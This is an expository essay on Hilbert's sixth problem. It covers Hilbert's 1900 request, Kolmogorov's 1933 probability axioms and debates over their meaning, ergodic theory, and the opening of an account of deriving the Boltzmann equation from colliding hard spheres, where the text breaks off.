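# Hilbert's sixth problem and the partial axiomatization of physics

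## What did Hilbert ask for in 1900?

Hilbert's sixth problem asks mathematicians to write an axiom system for physics, as the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) had just done for geometry. An axiom system is a short list of statements taken as given, from which the other statements of the theory are proved. Hilbert included the problem in a list of 23 unsolved problems for the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. According to *David Hilbert's 23 Fundamental Problems*, he presented ten of them in his speech at the Sorbonne on 8 August 1900. He wanted probability and mechanics treated first, and he did not say what would count as finishing.

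Mathematicians and physicists have since done parts of what Hilbert asked. Andrei Kolmogorov published axioms for probability in 1933, and others built axiom systems for several physical theories. Since 2024, mathematicians have derived the equations of dilute gases, and some equations of fluid motion, from the mechanics of colliding balls in a series of proofs. People still disagree on whether this amounts to a solution, partly because they read Hilbert's text, which is little more than a page long, in different ways.

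### The wording

In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1902) says that his work on the foundations of geometry suggests the problem "to treat in the same manner, by means of axioms, those physical sciences" where mathematics has an important part. He adds that "in the first rank are the theory of probabilities and mechanics". The quotations are from Mary Winston Newson's translation of the address, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in July 1902.

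Many later writers quote a slightly different sentence, such as "in which already today mathematics plays an important part" in Gorban's *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (2018). Hilbert's German includes "already today" (*schon heute*), but the 1902 translation omits it. The omission makes it easier to extend the request beyond the physics that was ready for such treatment in 1900 to theories that nobody had yet thought of.

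Hilbert then becomes more specific. He wants the study of the axioms of probability to go together with "a rigorous and satisfactory development of the method of mean values", particularly in the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules. For mechanics, he points to books on its foundations by the physicists Ernst Mach, Heinrich Hertz, Ludwig Boltzmann and Paul Volkmann, and asks mathematicians to join the discussion. Prompted by Boltzmann's book, he also wants mathematicians to work out in full the "limiting processes", only sketched by Boltzmann, that lead from the behaviour of atoms to "the laws of motion of continua". A continuum is matter that fills space without gaps, as water seems to.

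### The model: geometry in 1899

The book Hilbert had in mind was *The Foundations of Geometry*, which he published in June 1899 for the unveiling of a monument to Gauss and Weber. It grew out of lectures he gave at Göttingen in the winter of 1898–99, according to E. J. Townsend's preface to the English translation (Hilbert, 1950). As the historian of mathematics Leo Corry explains in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, Hilbert begins with three systems of objects, which he names points, lines and planes and does not define. Five groups of axioms state how these objects relate to one another: incidence (which points lie on which lines and planes), order (which point lies between which others), congruence (when two segments or angles are equal), parallels, and continuity. Nothing in a proof may depend on what a line looks like. One commentator, whom Gorban quotes, remarked that a person who had never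 seen a point or a straight line could apply axioms in this form.

Hilbert explained what he required of any axiom system under his second problem, a few pages before the sixth. (The *Bulletin* reprinted the full translation as Hilbert (2000), *Mathematical Problems*.) The axioms must contain "an exact and complete description" of the relations between the basic ideas of a science, and they serve as the definitions of those ideas. A statement counts as correct only if it follows from the axioms in a finite number of logical steps.

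Hilbert wanted the axioms to be independent, meaning that none follows from the others. To show that an axiom does not follow from the others, one constructs a model, a system of objects in which that axiom fails and all the others hold. The classic example is hyperbolic geometry, in which the axiom of parallels fails and the other axioms of Euclid's geometry hold. Independence is useful because it shows which theorems rest on which assumptions.

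In 1900 Hilbert cared most about consistency. He could reduce the consistency of geometry to that of arithmetic by interpreting geometrical objects in terms of numbers, so that each axiom becomes a statement of arithmetic and any contradiction among the axioms becomes a contradiction in arithmetic. His second problem asks for a proof that arithmetic itself is consistent. Corry notes that Hilbert had spent only two pages on consistency in his 1899 book.

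The third demand was for enough axioms to derive all the theorems that mathematicians already knew in the field. This is what Hilbert meant by "complete" in 1899, and Corry warns against reading the word in the sense Kurt Gödel gave it in 1930. Hilbert also asked for simple axioms, each with "no more than a single idea" in it, but he never gave a criterion for simplicity, so it remained a matter of taste.

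### Axioms for physics

Hilbert spends most of the rest of the sixth problem on how to apply these demands to physics. He proposes to begin with a small number of axioms that cover as large a class of phenomena as possible, and then to add axioms one at a time to reach more special theories. This follows the pattern of geometry, where the theorems that don't depend on the axiom of parallels are shared by Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry, and adding that axiom gives Euclidean geometry alone. Hilbert says the mathematician should also study "all logically possible theories", including those far from reality, and survey everything that follows from the chosen axioms.

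Hilbert wanted each new axiom checked for compatibility with the earlier ones. He complained that physicists add hypotheses when their experiments force them to, and rely on the same experiments or on "a certain physical intuition" to judge whether the hypotheses are compatible. He had been ruder in a letter that Corry quotes, written to the logician Gottlob Frege on 29 December 1899, which said that physicists who pile up axioms in this way "often allow sheer nonsense to appear in their investigations". Corry thinks Hilbert had in mind the confused state of the kinetic theory of gases. Hilbert also wanted compatibility proofs because trying to find one forces people to state their axioms exactly.

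A lecture course of 1905 gives the best idea of what he expected such work to look like. Corry's longer study, *David Hilbert and the Axiomatization of Physics (1894-1905)*, follows the lectures in detail. Hilbert took the parallelogram law, the rule for combining two forces into one. A physicist would define a force as three numbers, one for each direction in space, and add two forces by adding their numbers. One could take that as a single axiom. Hilbert thought this would be like starting geometry from the equation of a straight line, and he split the rule into six simpler statements:

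1. Any two forces A and B have a definite sum.
2. The order of addition makes no difference.
3. The grouping makes no difference when there are three or more.
4. Forces in the same direction add like lengths on a line: A + aA = (1 + a)A for every real number a.
5. If one rotates both forces by D, the sum rotates with them: D(A + B) = DA + DB.
6. Addition is continuous, so that small changes in A and B produce only a small change in A + B.

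Each statement is a plausible fact of experience. The French mathematician Gaston Darboux claimed that it takes these six to define the parallelogram law, and Georg Hamel later proved it. In 1903 Hilbert's student Rudolf Schimmack proved that the six are independent, using models that each satisfy all but one of them. Darboux showed that the sixth can be replaced by the assumption that the combined force lies in the plane of the two forces and inside the angle between them. Hamel showed that the fifth is unnecessary if the sum depends smoothly enough on A and B.

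Hilbert then gave three axioms for the balance of forces on a rigid body and said that the formulas for the lever and the inclined plane follow from them. Next he asked what one assumes about time, and suggested working out a "non-Galilean" mechanics in which the measurement of time depends on the kind of matter involved. He wanted to show which parts of ordinary mechanics depend on the uniform flow of time, though he didn't believe in the alternative himself. This mechanics is an example of the logically possible theories he had mentioned in Paris.

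In 1905, five years after the address, Hilbert told his students that the axiomatization of physics was still a very distant goal. He gave the parallelogram law, a small part of mechanics, as an example of an issue where the work was nearly complete.

### The two tasks and the three levels

Hilbert's requests about mean values and limiting processes concern how descriptions of the same matter at different scales fit together, rather than a list of axioms. For a gas there are three such descriptions.

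| Level | What one keeps track of | Law of change |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | The position and velocity of every particle, which is 6N numbers for N particles in space | Newton's laws of motion |
| Density over positions and velocities | A function f(t, x, v): how many particles there are at time t near the place x with a velocity near v | Boltzmann equation |
| Fluid | The density, the flow velocity and the temperature at each place and time | Euler or Navier–Stokes equations |

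A litre of air at room temperature holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to follow individually. The Boltzmann equation describes how the distribution of the particles' positions and velocities changes as they move and collide. The Euler and Navier–Stokes equations are the standard equations of fluid motion without and with viscosity, respectively, and they do not refer to particles.

Mean values connect the lower two rows of the table. Integrating f over all velocities gives the density of the fluid, ρ = ∫ f dv. The flow velocity is the average velocity of the particles at a place, u = (1/ρ) ∫ v f dv, and the temperature is proportional to the average of |v − u|², the squared deviation of the particles' velocities from the flow. Physicists had calculated with such averages for decades, and Hilbert wanted to know what justifies them. This is a question about probability, because a real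 gas is one particular collection of molecules, and using an average assumes that this collection behaves like a typical one.

Limiting processes are needed because a finite number of particles is not a continuum. The fluid equations can hold exactly only in a limit, as the particles become more numerous and smaller, and the mathematical task is to prove that averages over the particles approach a solution of those equations in that limit. Boltzmann had indicated such a process without carrying it out. Hilbert did not specify which limit to take, which fluid equations to reach, or which kinds of flow the result should cover, and these choices matter a great deal in later work.

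Hilbert also did not say that the route from atoms to the fluid should pass through the middle level, the equation for f. Gorban thinks that Hilbert seems to have presumed this step, but that one can leave it out. He points to work by Laure Saint-Raymond and her co-authors that aims to go from atoms to continua without it. Hilbert himself mentions the kinetic theory of gases only when discussing probability.

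He also mentioned the opposite task of starting from axioms for matter that fills space continuously and deriving from them, by a limit, the laws of motion of rigid bodies. This raises the question of whether two axiom systems are equivalent, which Hilbert says is always "of great theoretical interest".

### What Hilbert had in mind

Corry argues that a physicist's standards for mechanics shaped Hilbert's axioms of geometry, and that the sixth problem applied those standards to physics again. Many historians used to treat the problem as an oddity on a list of pure mathematics, and some called it a slip. But Hilbert regarded geometry as a natural science. He told his students in 1891 that nobody can find the properties of space by pure reflection, any more than the law of gravitation, because space comes to us through the senses. In his lectures of 1893–94 he borrowed from Hertz the idea that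 axioms are images of things, such that the logical consequences of the images are images of the consequences in nature. Hertz judged physical theories by whether they were permissible (roughly, free of contradiction), correct and appropriate, and Corry traces Hilbert's demands for independence and simplicity to the last of the three.

Hilbert thought axioms could be revised in light of experiment. He often cited Gauss's measurement of the angles of a large triangle between three mountain peaks, which agreed with Euclid. If a later measurement disagreed, he said, the axiom of parallels would probably be the one to change, and the other axioms could stay. In an 1899 course he said that mechanics differed from geometry because it was younger. Physicists agreed on its basic facts but were still changing how they arranged its concepts. On this view, axioms come late in a theory's development.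 In 1905 he compared science to a building whose owners first make comfortable rooms, then reinforce the foundations when cracks appear, and he called this the healthy way to build.

Corry also attributes the problem's appearance in 1900 to Hilbert's meeting with Boltzmann in Munich some months before the Paris congress. Boltzmann lectured there on recent developments in physics and declined to "lift the veil that conceals the future". Hilbert opened his Paris address by asking who would not be glad to lift it. Probability looks out of place among the physical sciences, but Hilbert's source for it was the Göttingen actuarial mathematician Georg Bohlmann, and Hilbert's 1905 lectures show that he was thinking of insurance and errors in astronomical observation as well as gases.

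Corry dates Hilbert's active work on axiomatizing physics from at least 1894 to 1932, a longer period than for any other problem on the list. His 1905 course covered mechanics, thermodynamics, probability, kinetic theory, insurance mathematics, electrodynamics and psychophysics (the measurement of sensation), and by the end of his career he had taught most of the important fields of physics. In 1912 he published a class of solutions of the Boltzmann equation, and in 1915 he presented equations of gravitation as part of an axiomatic foundation for all of physics.

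Stephen Brush, a historian of kinetic theory, took a dissenting view of the 1912 work. He concluded that Hilbert was merely looking for another use for his theory of integral equations, since he calculated no properties of gases and ignored the dispute over irreversibility. But Hilbert's lecture courses included kinetic theory seven years earlier, which suggests that his interest in gases was more than a passing one. The courses don't show that Hilbert himself worked on the limit from atoms to fluids, and Brush is right about what the 1912 paper leaves out.

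### Three readings of the request

Hilbert's text supports at least three readings of what he asked for. People who say the problem is solved usually have a different reading in mind from people who say it never will be.

- **All of physics.** The title is "Mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics", and the headline sentence covers every physical science with enough mathematics in it. Gorban proposes to take the title seriously, in which case the goal is a theory that has the real universe among its possible worlds. He allows that no such theory free of contradiction may exist. Even on a humbler version the work goes on for as long as physicists produce new theories, as Hilbert's own later lectures suggest.
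- **The two named sciences.** Here the request is for axiom systems for probability and for mechanics that meet the standards of 1899. Kolmogorov's axioms are the obvious candidate for the first half.
- **The two named tasks.** Here one asks for a rigorous method of mean values and for the limits that lead from atoms to continua. Gorban separates these "two specific problems" from the "programmatic call" in the headline, and the recent theorems about colliding particles belong under this reading.

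Mathematicians can prove theorems about the two tasks, but Hilbert's phrasing suggests that they are not the main content of the problem. He says that work on mean values "seems to me desirable" and that Boltzmann's book "suggests" the limits, and Corry takes the books on mechanics as examples of what he meant by the wider call. Completing the tasks would not axiomatize the two sciences either. A proof that fluid equations follow from Newton's laws assumes those laws, and leaves open whether they are independent of one another or how best to split them into simple axioms. Conversely, someone could write an impeccable axiom system for the mechanics of particles and be no closer to deriving the motion of water.

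Corry considers the sixth problem a general task "for whose complete fulfillment Hilbert set no clear criteria", and thinks that the standard Hilbert set for a solved problem at the start of the same address does not apply to it. The twentieth and twenty-third problems, on differential equations and the calculus of variations, are open-ended in the same way. In 1922 the physicist Max Born, who had worked closely with Hilbert's ideas, described the request as a rule of method that one should state one's assumptions at the beginning, then stop and find out whether any are superfluous or contradict each other.

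## Did Kolmogorov's axioms settle the probability part?

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933 in a short German book, the *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("basic concepts of the calculus of probability"). Most mathematicians think it answers the probability half of Hilbert's request, and by the standards Hilbert applied to geometry it does so very well. It less clearly answers everything he put under that heading. He also wanted a theory of mean values for gases, and anyone who uses probability in physics needs some account of what probabilities refer to.

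### Attempts before 1933

Textbooks in 1900 defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. Two rules followed from this definition. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that both of two events happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

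The problem was the phrase "equally likely". Krengel (2025), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's "Grundbegriffe"*, gives an example from a 1912 textbook by Andrei Markov, in which an urn holds balls of four colours in unknown proportions. Markov held that the probability of drawing colour 1 is 1/4, because all colours are equally possible. But if we learn that colour 1 is the rarest, colour 2 the next rarest and so on, he thought we should refrain from assuming any probabilities, even though we now know more about the urn.

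Georg Bohlmann, an actuarial mathematician and Hilbert's colleague at Göttingen, made the two rules into axioms. Krengel argues, on circumstantial evidence, that Bohlmann also gave Hilbert the idea to include probability in the sixth problem. Hilbert's text cites a lecture Bohlmann gave for high-school teachers, apparently to credit him, though the lecture has almost nothing to do with axioms. Krengel also finds no sign that Hilbert had thought about axioms for probability before he knew of Bohlmann's work.

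*On the Contributions of Georg Bohlmann to Probability Theory* (Krengel, 2011) reprints Bohlmann's axioms. In the first version, each event has a positive proper fraction as its probability, a certain event has probability 1 and an impossible one 0, and the addition and multiplication rules hold. Bohlmann never explained what an event is. His multiplication rule also used the probability of one event given another, which he had not defined, so the rule was really a definition of it. When Hilbert presented the system in his 1905 lectures, he remarked that it was not yet clear which statements were definitions and which were axioms.

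Bohlmann gave a much better version in Rome in 1908, with a proper definition of conditional probability and the first exact definition of independence for any number of events. Hardly anyone noticed, and Kolmogorov later credited the work on independence to someone else. A joke in Göttingen around that time was that a probability is a number between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known, and Krengel suspects that Bohlmann was the target.

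Ugo Broggi wrote a thesis on the subject under Hilbert in 1907. According to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), he used only two axioms, that the sure event has probability 1 and that the addition rule holds. He then defined probability in the old way, as a ratio of case counts or areas, and checked that this ratio obeys the axioms. Broggi also claimed that the addition rule for two events implies the rule for an infinite sequence, which Hugo Steinhaus showed to be false in 1923.

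The applied mathematician Richard von Mises took another route in 1919 and defined probability by frequency. His basic object is the collective, an infinite sequence of outcomes that satisfies two axioms:

- The relative frequency of each outcome converges to a limit as the sequence goes on. This limit is the probability of the outcome.
- The limit stays the same in any subsequence that one selects without knowledge of the future. One may use the outcomes so far to decide whether to include the next one.

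Under the selection axiom, a gambler cannot improve the odds by choosing when to bet. Von Mises derived the addition and multiplication rules from operations that make new collectives out of old ones. He defined probability only for collectives, whereas Bohlmann had left it undefined, just as Hilbert had left points and lines undefined.

### The axioms of 1933

Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of his book, wants probability developed from axioms "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra". He refers to Hilbert's geometry for the principle that it does not matter what the elements are. He begins with a set E, whose elements are the possible outcomes, and a collection F of subsets of E, which are the events. When one throws a die, for example, the event of an even number is the set {2, 4, 6}. The axioms are:

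- **Axiom I.** F is a field of sets. This means that if A and B belong to F, so do their union, their intersection and their difference.
- **Axiom II.** F contains E.
- **Axiom III.** Each A in F has a non-negative real number P(A), the probability of A.
- **Axiom IV.** P(E) = 1.
- **Axiom V.** P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever no outcome belongs to both A and B.
- **Axiom VI.** If A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … is a decreasing sequence of events and no element belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0.

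Mathematicians now call E, F and P together a probability space. Kolmogorov proved the first five axioms consistent by giving a model with a single outcome of probability 1, which also satisfies Axiom VI. He added that the system is not complete. This is deliberate, because the axioms have to fit different probability spaces, such as those for a coin and a die, much as the axioms for groups in algebra fit many different groups. The system did very well by Hilbert's older standard of completeness, which was having enough axioms to derive the known theorems. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet said in 1937 that Kolmogorov's achievement was to take responsibility for saying that nothing further was needed. Shafer and Vovk broadly agree and describe the book as a synthesis of other people's mathematics in 62 pages, although later probabilists did have to add to it.

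Axiom VI, the axiom of continuity, is superfluous if F is finite and independent of the others if F is infinite. Given the other five, it is equivalent to countable additivity, the addition rule for infinite sequences that Broggi thought he could get for free. Let A₁, A₂, … be events that do not overlap, and let A be their union. Write Bₙ for what remains of A after one removes A₁ to Aₙ. By Axiom V,

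P(A) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Bₙ).

No outcome belongs to every Bₙ, so P(Bₙ) tends to 0 by Axiom VI, and P(A) is therefore the sum of the infinite series P(A₁) + P(A₂) + ….

Kolmogorov limited himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy Axiom VI because researchers had found them expedient, and he did not claim that nature obeys the axiom. He thought that any real observation involves finitely many events and that infinite systems are idealized models.

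For conditional probability, Kolmogorov needed no further axiom. If P(A) > 0, the conditional probability of B given A is by definition

P_A(B) = P(AB) / P(A),

where AB is the event that both happen. The multiplication rule follows at once, and Bayes' theorem takes a few more lines. The formula breaks down when P(A) = 0, as it does when A is the event that a continuous quantity has one exact value. For such cases Kolmogorov defined the conditional probability of B given a quantity u as a function of the value of u. Its average over any range of values, provided the range has positive probability, must equal the ordinary conditional probability of B given that u lies in the range. A theorem that Otton Nikodym had proved in 1930 guarantees that the function exists and is unique apart from a set of values of probability 0.

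The definition cleared up a paradox that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 about the probability that two random points on a sphere lie within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. Comparing areas gives about 2.1 in a million. But one could also draw the great circle through both points and divide it into 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes each, starting at the first point. To be close enough, the second point must fall in one of the two arcs next to the first, which gives a probability of 2/2,160, or about 9.3 in ten thousand.

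Kolmogorov argued that conditioning on one great circle, an event of probability 0, has no meaning until one says which family of circles it belongs to. If the family is all the meridians through the first point, the second point is not uniformly distributed along its meridian. Émile Borel had given a more physical explanation in 1909, by replacing the circle with a thin bundle of meridians. The bundle is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, one of which is the first point, so little of its area lies near that point. Shafer and Vovk think Kolmogorov's formal answer cannot entirely replace that of Borel, who also asked how someone would measure the circle.

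### An endless series of coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. An outcome is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. Events that depend only on the first n tosses are easy to assign probabilities to, because there are 2ⁿ possible beginnings and each has probability 2⁻ⁿ. These events form a field and, with these probabilities, satisfy Axioms I–V. It is harder to assign probabilities to events that no finite number of tosses can settle, such as the event that the share of heads converges to 1/2.

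Kolmogorov's extension theorem covers such events. It starts with a joint probability distribution for every finite group of variables. Leaving a variable out of a group must give the distribution already assigned to the smaller group. If this condition holds and the variables are real numbers, exactly one countably additive probability on the infinite sequences gives every finite group its assigned distribution. For the coin, the condition is that 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻ⁿ, since the next toss is either heads or tails.

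Percy Daniell had proved almost the same theorem in 1919 without thinking of probability, and Kolmogorov did not cite him. Shafer and Vovk point out two limits of the theorem. Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen showed in 1948 that it fails for variables with values in arbitrary spaces. It also assigns probabilities to too few events when time is continuous. For Brownian motion (the jitter of a particle in a liquid), those events do not include the set of continuous paths.

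Using this probability, we can prove that the share of heads converges to 1/2 and see where Axiom VI comes in. The probability that the share after n tosses differs from 1/2 by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²). The share is therefore probably close to 1/2 after any one large number of tosses, but convergence is a claim about all large n together. To bound many deviations at once, we consider only the square numbers n = k². The probability of a deviation greater than ε for at least one k from K + 1 to M is at most the sum of the terms 1/(4k²ε²), which is less than 1/(4Kε²) however large M is.

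The argument so far needs only Axioms I–V. Letting M go to infinity requires Axiom VI, and then the probability of any deviation at a square beyond K² is at most 1/(4Kε²), which shrinks to 0 as K grows. Between k² and (k + 1)² tosses, the share of heads can move by at most 2/k, so it is enough to bound the deviations at the squares. Repeating the argument for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shows that the share converges to 1/2 with probability 1. This is the strong law of large numbers, which Borel published in 1909 with an imperfect proof.

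Without Axiom VI, this conclusion does not follow. Whether the share of heads converges to 1/2 does not depend on the first n tosses, for any n. Every finite sequence of tosses therefore has some continuations for which the share converges to 1/2 and others for which it does not. As a result, one can extend the probabilities of finite sequences so that Axioms I–V hold and convergence to 1/2 has any probability we choose from 0 to 1.

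Vovk (2026) gives a more extreme case in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. He proves that there is a finitely additive probability, meaning one that satisfies Axioms I–V, under which heads has probability 0 on every toss and yet is certain to come up at some time. For any fixed number of tosses, its predictions match those for a coin that never lands heads. Nobody can write this probability down explicitly, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice or something similar. Axiom VI excludes it, since a countable sum of zeros is zero.

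### What do the numbers refer to?

Kolmogorov gave this question about two pages. He assumes a set of conditions that one can repeat any number of times, such as tossing a coin twice. Under further conditions, "which we shall not discuss here", an event A has a number P(A) with two properties. Vovk calls them Principles A and B:

- **Principle A.** If one repeats the conditions many times, it is practically certain that the relative frequency of A will differ very little from P(A).
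- **Principle B.** If P(A) is very small, it is practically certain that A will not happen when one realizes the conditions just once.

Principle A motivates the first five axioms but does not support the sixth. Frequencies lie between 0 and 1, and the frequencies of mutually exclusive events add up, so it is natural to require the same of probabilities.

Principle B is a form of Cournot's principle, later named after the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1843 that probability has a bearing on the world only because events of vanishingly small probability do not happen. Yet any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁰, and every run of 100 tosses produces one such sequence. The principle therefore has to be about an event picked out in advance, and someone has to decide what counts as very small. Borel suggested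 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. The textbook writer Emanuel Czuber rejected the principle because an event can still happen however small its probability. Shafer and Vovk find the dispute partly verbal, since both sides would act as if the event were not going to happen, but they add that Cournot's side had a reason to insist because it wanted a definite prediction.

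Principle A does not follow from Principle B alone. The derivation treats a million tosses as one experiment to which Principle B applies, and assumes that the tosses are independent. By the bound 1/(4nε²), the share of heads then misses 1/2 by more than 0.01 with probability at most 1/400, which one might call small enough to neglect. Vovk thinks the best explanation for why Kolmogorov has both principles is that Principle A provides a way to measure probabilities. Vovk also finds a slip in Kolmogorov's remark that an event of probability 0 might still turn up in a long enough series of trials. The remark is compatible with Axioms I–V, as the strange coin above shows, but not with Axiom VI.

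So the axioms contain no criterion for deciding whether a real system satisfies them. Defenders of the verdict "solved" can reply that the same is true of geometry. Krengel notes that Euclid's axioms don't describe how to measure an angle either. On this view, connecting a theory with measurements is a separate job. Hilbert left it to experiment whether the axiom of parallels holds in physical space. The reply seems right by the standard of 1899, but it is weaker given that Hilbert listed probability among the physical sciences. Gorban points out that by 1933 one of those sciences, quantum mechanics, was already using quite different rules for probability.

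Von Mises never accepted that one could leave probability undefined. He regarded probability theory as a natural science of mass phenomena, so he thought an axiom system without frequencies left out its subject matter. But his own foundation had a flaw. In 1939 Jean Ville showed that in some collectives the share of heads converges to 1/2 without ever falling below it. Shafer and Vovk (2018) explain in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that a gambler who only chooses when to bet cannot exploit a collective, but one who also varies the stakes sometimes can. In Kolmogorov's theory, the sequences whose share of heads never falls below 1/2 have probability 0.

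Kolmogorov gave a different reason in a 1939 letter to Fréchet. He thought that only a finite version of the collective would reflect experience truthfully, and that nobody could make a finite version rigorous. Von Mises's way of building the mathematics did not prevail, but Kolmogorov shared his concern about what the mathematics means. He credited von Mises as the main model for his two pages, and in the 1960s he returned to the foundations of probability with a new approach based on algorithms.

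The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, by contrast, thought Axiom VI was too strong. He held that a probability is one person's degree of belief, measured by the price at which that person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices produces a certain loss. Coherent prices obey the addition rule for two mutually exclusive events, since otherwise someone could make money by buying the tickets separately and selling them together, or the reverse. The argument does not establish countable additivity. De Finetti's standard example is a lottery over all the whole numbers with no number favoured. Axiom VI rules this out because the probabilities must sum to 1, but they sum to infinity if each number has the same positive probability and to 0 if each has probability 0. Axioms I–V allow each number to have probability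 0, and de Finetti saw no reason for an axiom to forbid that opinion.

There are two good replies. The first is that a person who prices every ticket in this lottery at 0 will give them all away, and must then pay out 1 whichever number comes up. This loss is certain, but it takes infinitely many bets, and de Finetti allowed only finitely many. The second reply concerns conditional probability. Suppose two people hold independent numbers from such a lottery. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many are smaller, so the second number is larger with probability 1. By the same reasoning, given the second number, the first is larger with probability 1. Kolmogorov's definition requires the overall probability that the second number is larger to be the average of its conditional probabilities, whichever number is given. That average is 1 if the first number is given and 0 if the second is,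 so no overall probability meets the requirement. De Finetti knew of such cases and accepted them. Fréchet debated countable additivity with him in 1930, but Kolmogorov defended it only as expedient, and expedience is still the best argument for it. Giving up Axiom VI to allow lotteries that nobody can hold would mean giving up the strong law and much of modern probability.

### The mean values in gas theory

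Hilbert also wanted a rigorous method of mean values alongside the axioms. Shafer and Vovk regard the new theory of integration as a partial answer. Kolmogorov defined the mean value of a quantity as its integral over the probability space, for any set of outcomes, which gives an exact meaning to an average over all possible states of a gas. The definition does not explain why a gas should behave in accordance with that average.

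A pressure gauge records an average over time of the impacts of molecules from one particular gas, while kinetic theory calculates an average over all the states that a gas with that energy could be in. Boltzmann had justified using the second average in place of the first by supposing that a gas eventually passes through every such state, but in 1913 Artur Rosenthal and Michel Plancherel independently proved that no single path can pass through them all.

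George David Birkhoff and John von Neumann found a replacement in 1931 and 1932 with the ergodic theorems. Let x(t) be the state of the system at time t, and let f be a quantity such as the force on a wall. Suppose that the motion preserves probability, meaning that a set of states has the same probability after the motion has carried it along. Newton's laws guarantee this if one measures probability by volume in the space of positions and velocities. Birkhoff proved that the time average

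(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f(x(t)) dt

converges as T goes to infinity for all starting states, apart from a set of probability 0. Von Neumann had proved convergence in mean square, which means that the squared distance from the limit, averaged over starting states, tends to 0. The limit equals the mean of f over all states if the system is ergodic. A system is ergodic if one cannot divide its states into two sets, each of positive probability, such that the motion never leads from one to the other.

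The strong law for coins is a special case. Let the "motion" delete the first toss of an infinite sequence, and let f be 1 if the first toss is heads and 0 otherwise. The time average of f is then the share of heads, and the mean of f is 1/2.

The ergodic theorems are of limited use for gases. To use them, one must prove that the gas is ergodic, which is very hard. Yakov Sinai did this in 1970 for two hard discs, and proofs for larger numbers of balls took decades more. The theorems also concern infinitely long times. A gas of 10²² molecules would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to come near most of its possible states, yet a pressure gauge settles in a fraction of a second. Aleksandr Khinchin argued in the 1940s that ergodicity is therefore not the main point. Quantities like pressure are sums over huge numbers of molecules, so they have nearly the same value in almost all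 states, even without ergodicity.

We need Cournot's principle again to deal with the exceptional set. If every ball in a box bounces straight up and down on its own vertical line and never meets another ball, the balls will do so forever, and their time averages will differ from the textbook values. Such starting states have probability 0, but to conclude that no real gas is in one, we have to assume that events of probability 0, measured by volume, don't happen.

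Most importantly, the ergodic theorems are about a gas in equilibrium, but Hilbert's interest in Boltzmann extended to how a gas changes, such as how it spreads through a room and how its mean values evolve as it spreads. To describe such changes, Boltzmann had assumed that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are independent. Kolmogorov wrote that one of the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences is to state exactly when we may regard real events as independent, but he put this problem beyond the scope of his book.

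## How does an equation for a gas come out of colliding particles?

When Boltzmann published his equation for gases in 1872, nobody could say whether the laws of mechanics allow the independence he had assumed. In 1975 the American mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford proved that the equation follows from mechanics for a gas of hard balls, in a particular limit and for a time so short that most of the balls have not yet collided.

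### Balls that bounce

The hard-sphere gas consists of N identical balls of diameter ε. Each ball moves in a straight line at constant speed until it touches another, and then the two bounce off each other without losing energy. The balls do not spin or attract one another.

Suppose that two balls with velocities v and v₁ touch, and let ω be the arrow of length 1 that points along the line between their centres. Their velocities after the collision are

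v′ = v − ((v − v₁)·ω) ω
v₁′ = v₁ + ((v − v₁)·ω) ω.

The balls exchange the parts of their velocities that lie along the line of centres and keep the rest. If a ball hits a resting ball head-on at speed 1, it stops and the other moves off at speed 1. If the line of centres is at 45 degrees to the first ball's path, both balls leave at speed 1/√2, at right angles to each other. Both collisions conserve momentum and energy. Applying the rule twice gives back the original velocities.

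The balls' positions and velocities at one moment determine their whole motion, forwards and backwards in time. The exceptions, such as starting states that lead to three balls meeting at once, have total volume zero in the space of all states. Reversing every velocity at some moment would make the balls retrace their paths exactly.

### The Boltzmann equation

As before, f(t, x, v) is the density of balls over positions and velocities, now scaled so that the total is 1. Let α be the collision rate, which is N times ε^(d−1) in d dimensions. The Boltzmann equation for hard spheres is

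∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf = α ∫∫ [f(v′) f(v₁′) − f(v) f(v₁)] ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ dω dv₁.

Every f on the right is taken at the same t and x, and the integral runs over all velocities v₁ of a collision partner and all directions ω. The equation has three parts:

- **Transport** is the left-hand side. If there were no collisions, the right-hand side would be zero and the balls would simply drift, so that f(t, x, v) = f(0, x − vt, v).
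- **Loss** is the term with f(v) f(v₁). A ball with velocity v meets a partner with velocity v₁ and comes away with some other velocity.
- **Gain** is the term with f(v′) f(v₁′). Because the collision rule is its own inverse, a collision between balls with velocities v′ and v₁′ produces a ball with velocity v.

The last factor is the speed at which the two balls approach each other along the line through their centres, or 0 if they are moving apart. Pairs that approach faster therefore collide more often.

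The two products in Boltzmann's equation come from the assumption of molecular chaos. Mechanics alone gives an almost identical equation, with the products replaced by the joint density f₂ of two touching balls, one at x with velocity v and the other with velocity v₁. To get a closed equation for f, Boltzmann replaced f₂ with f(v) f(v₁), which is correct if the two balls are statistically independent. He also ignored the small distance between their centres.

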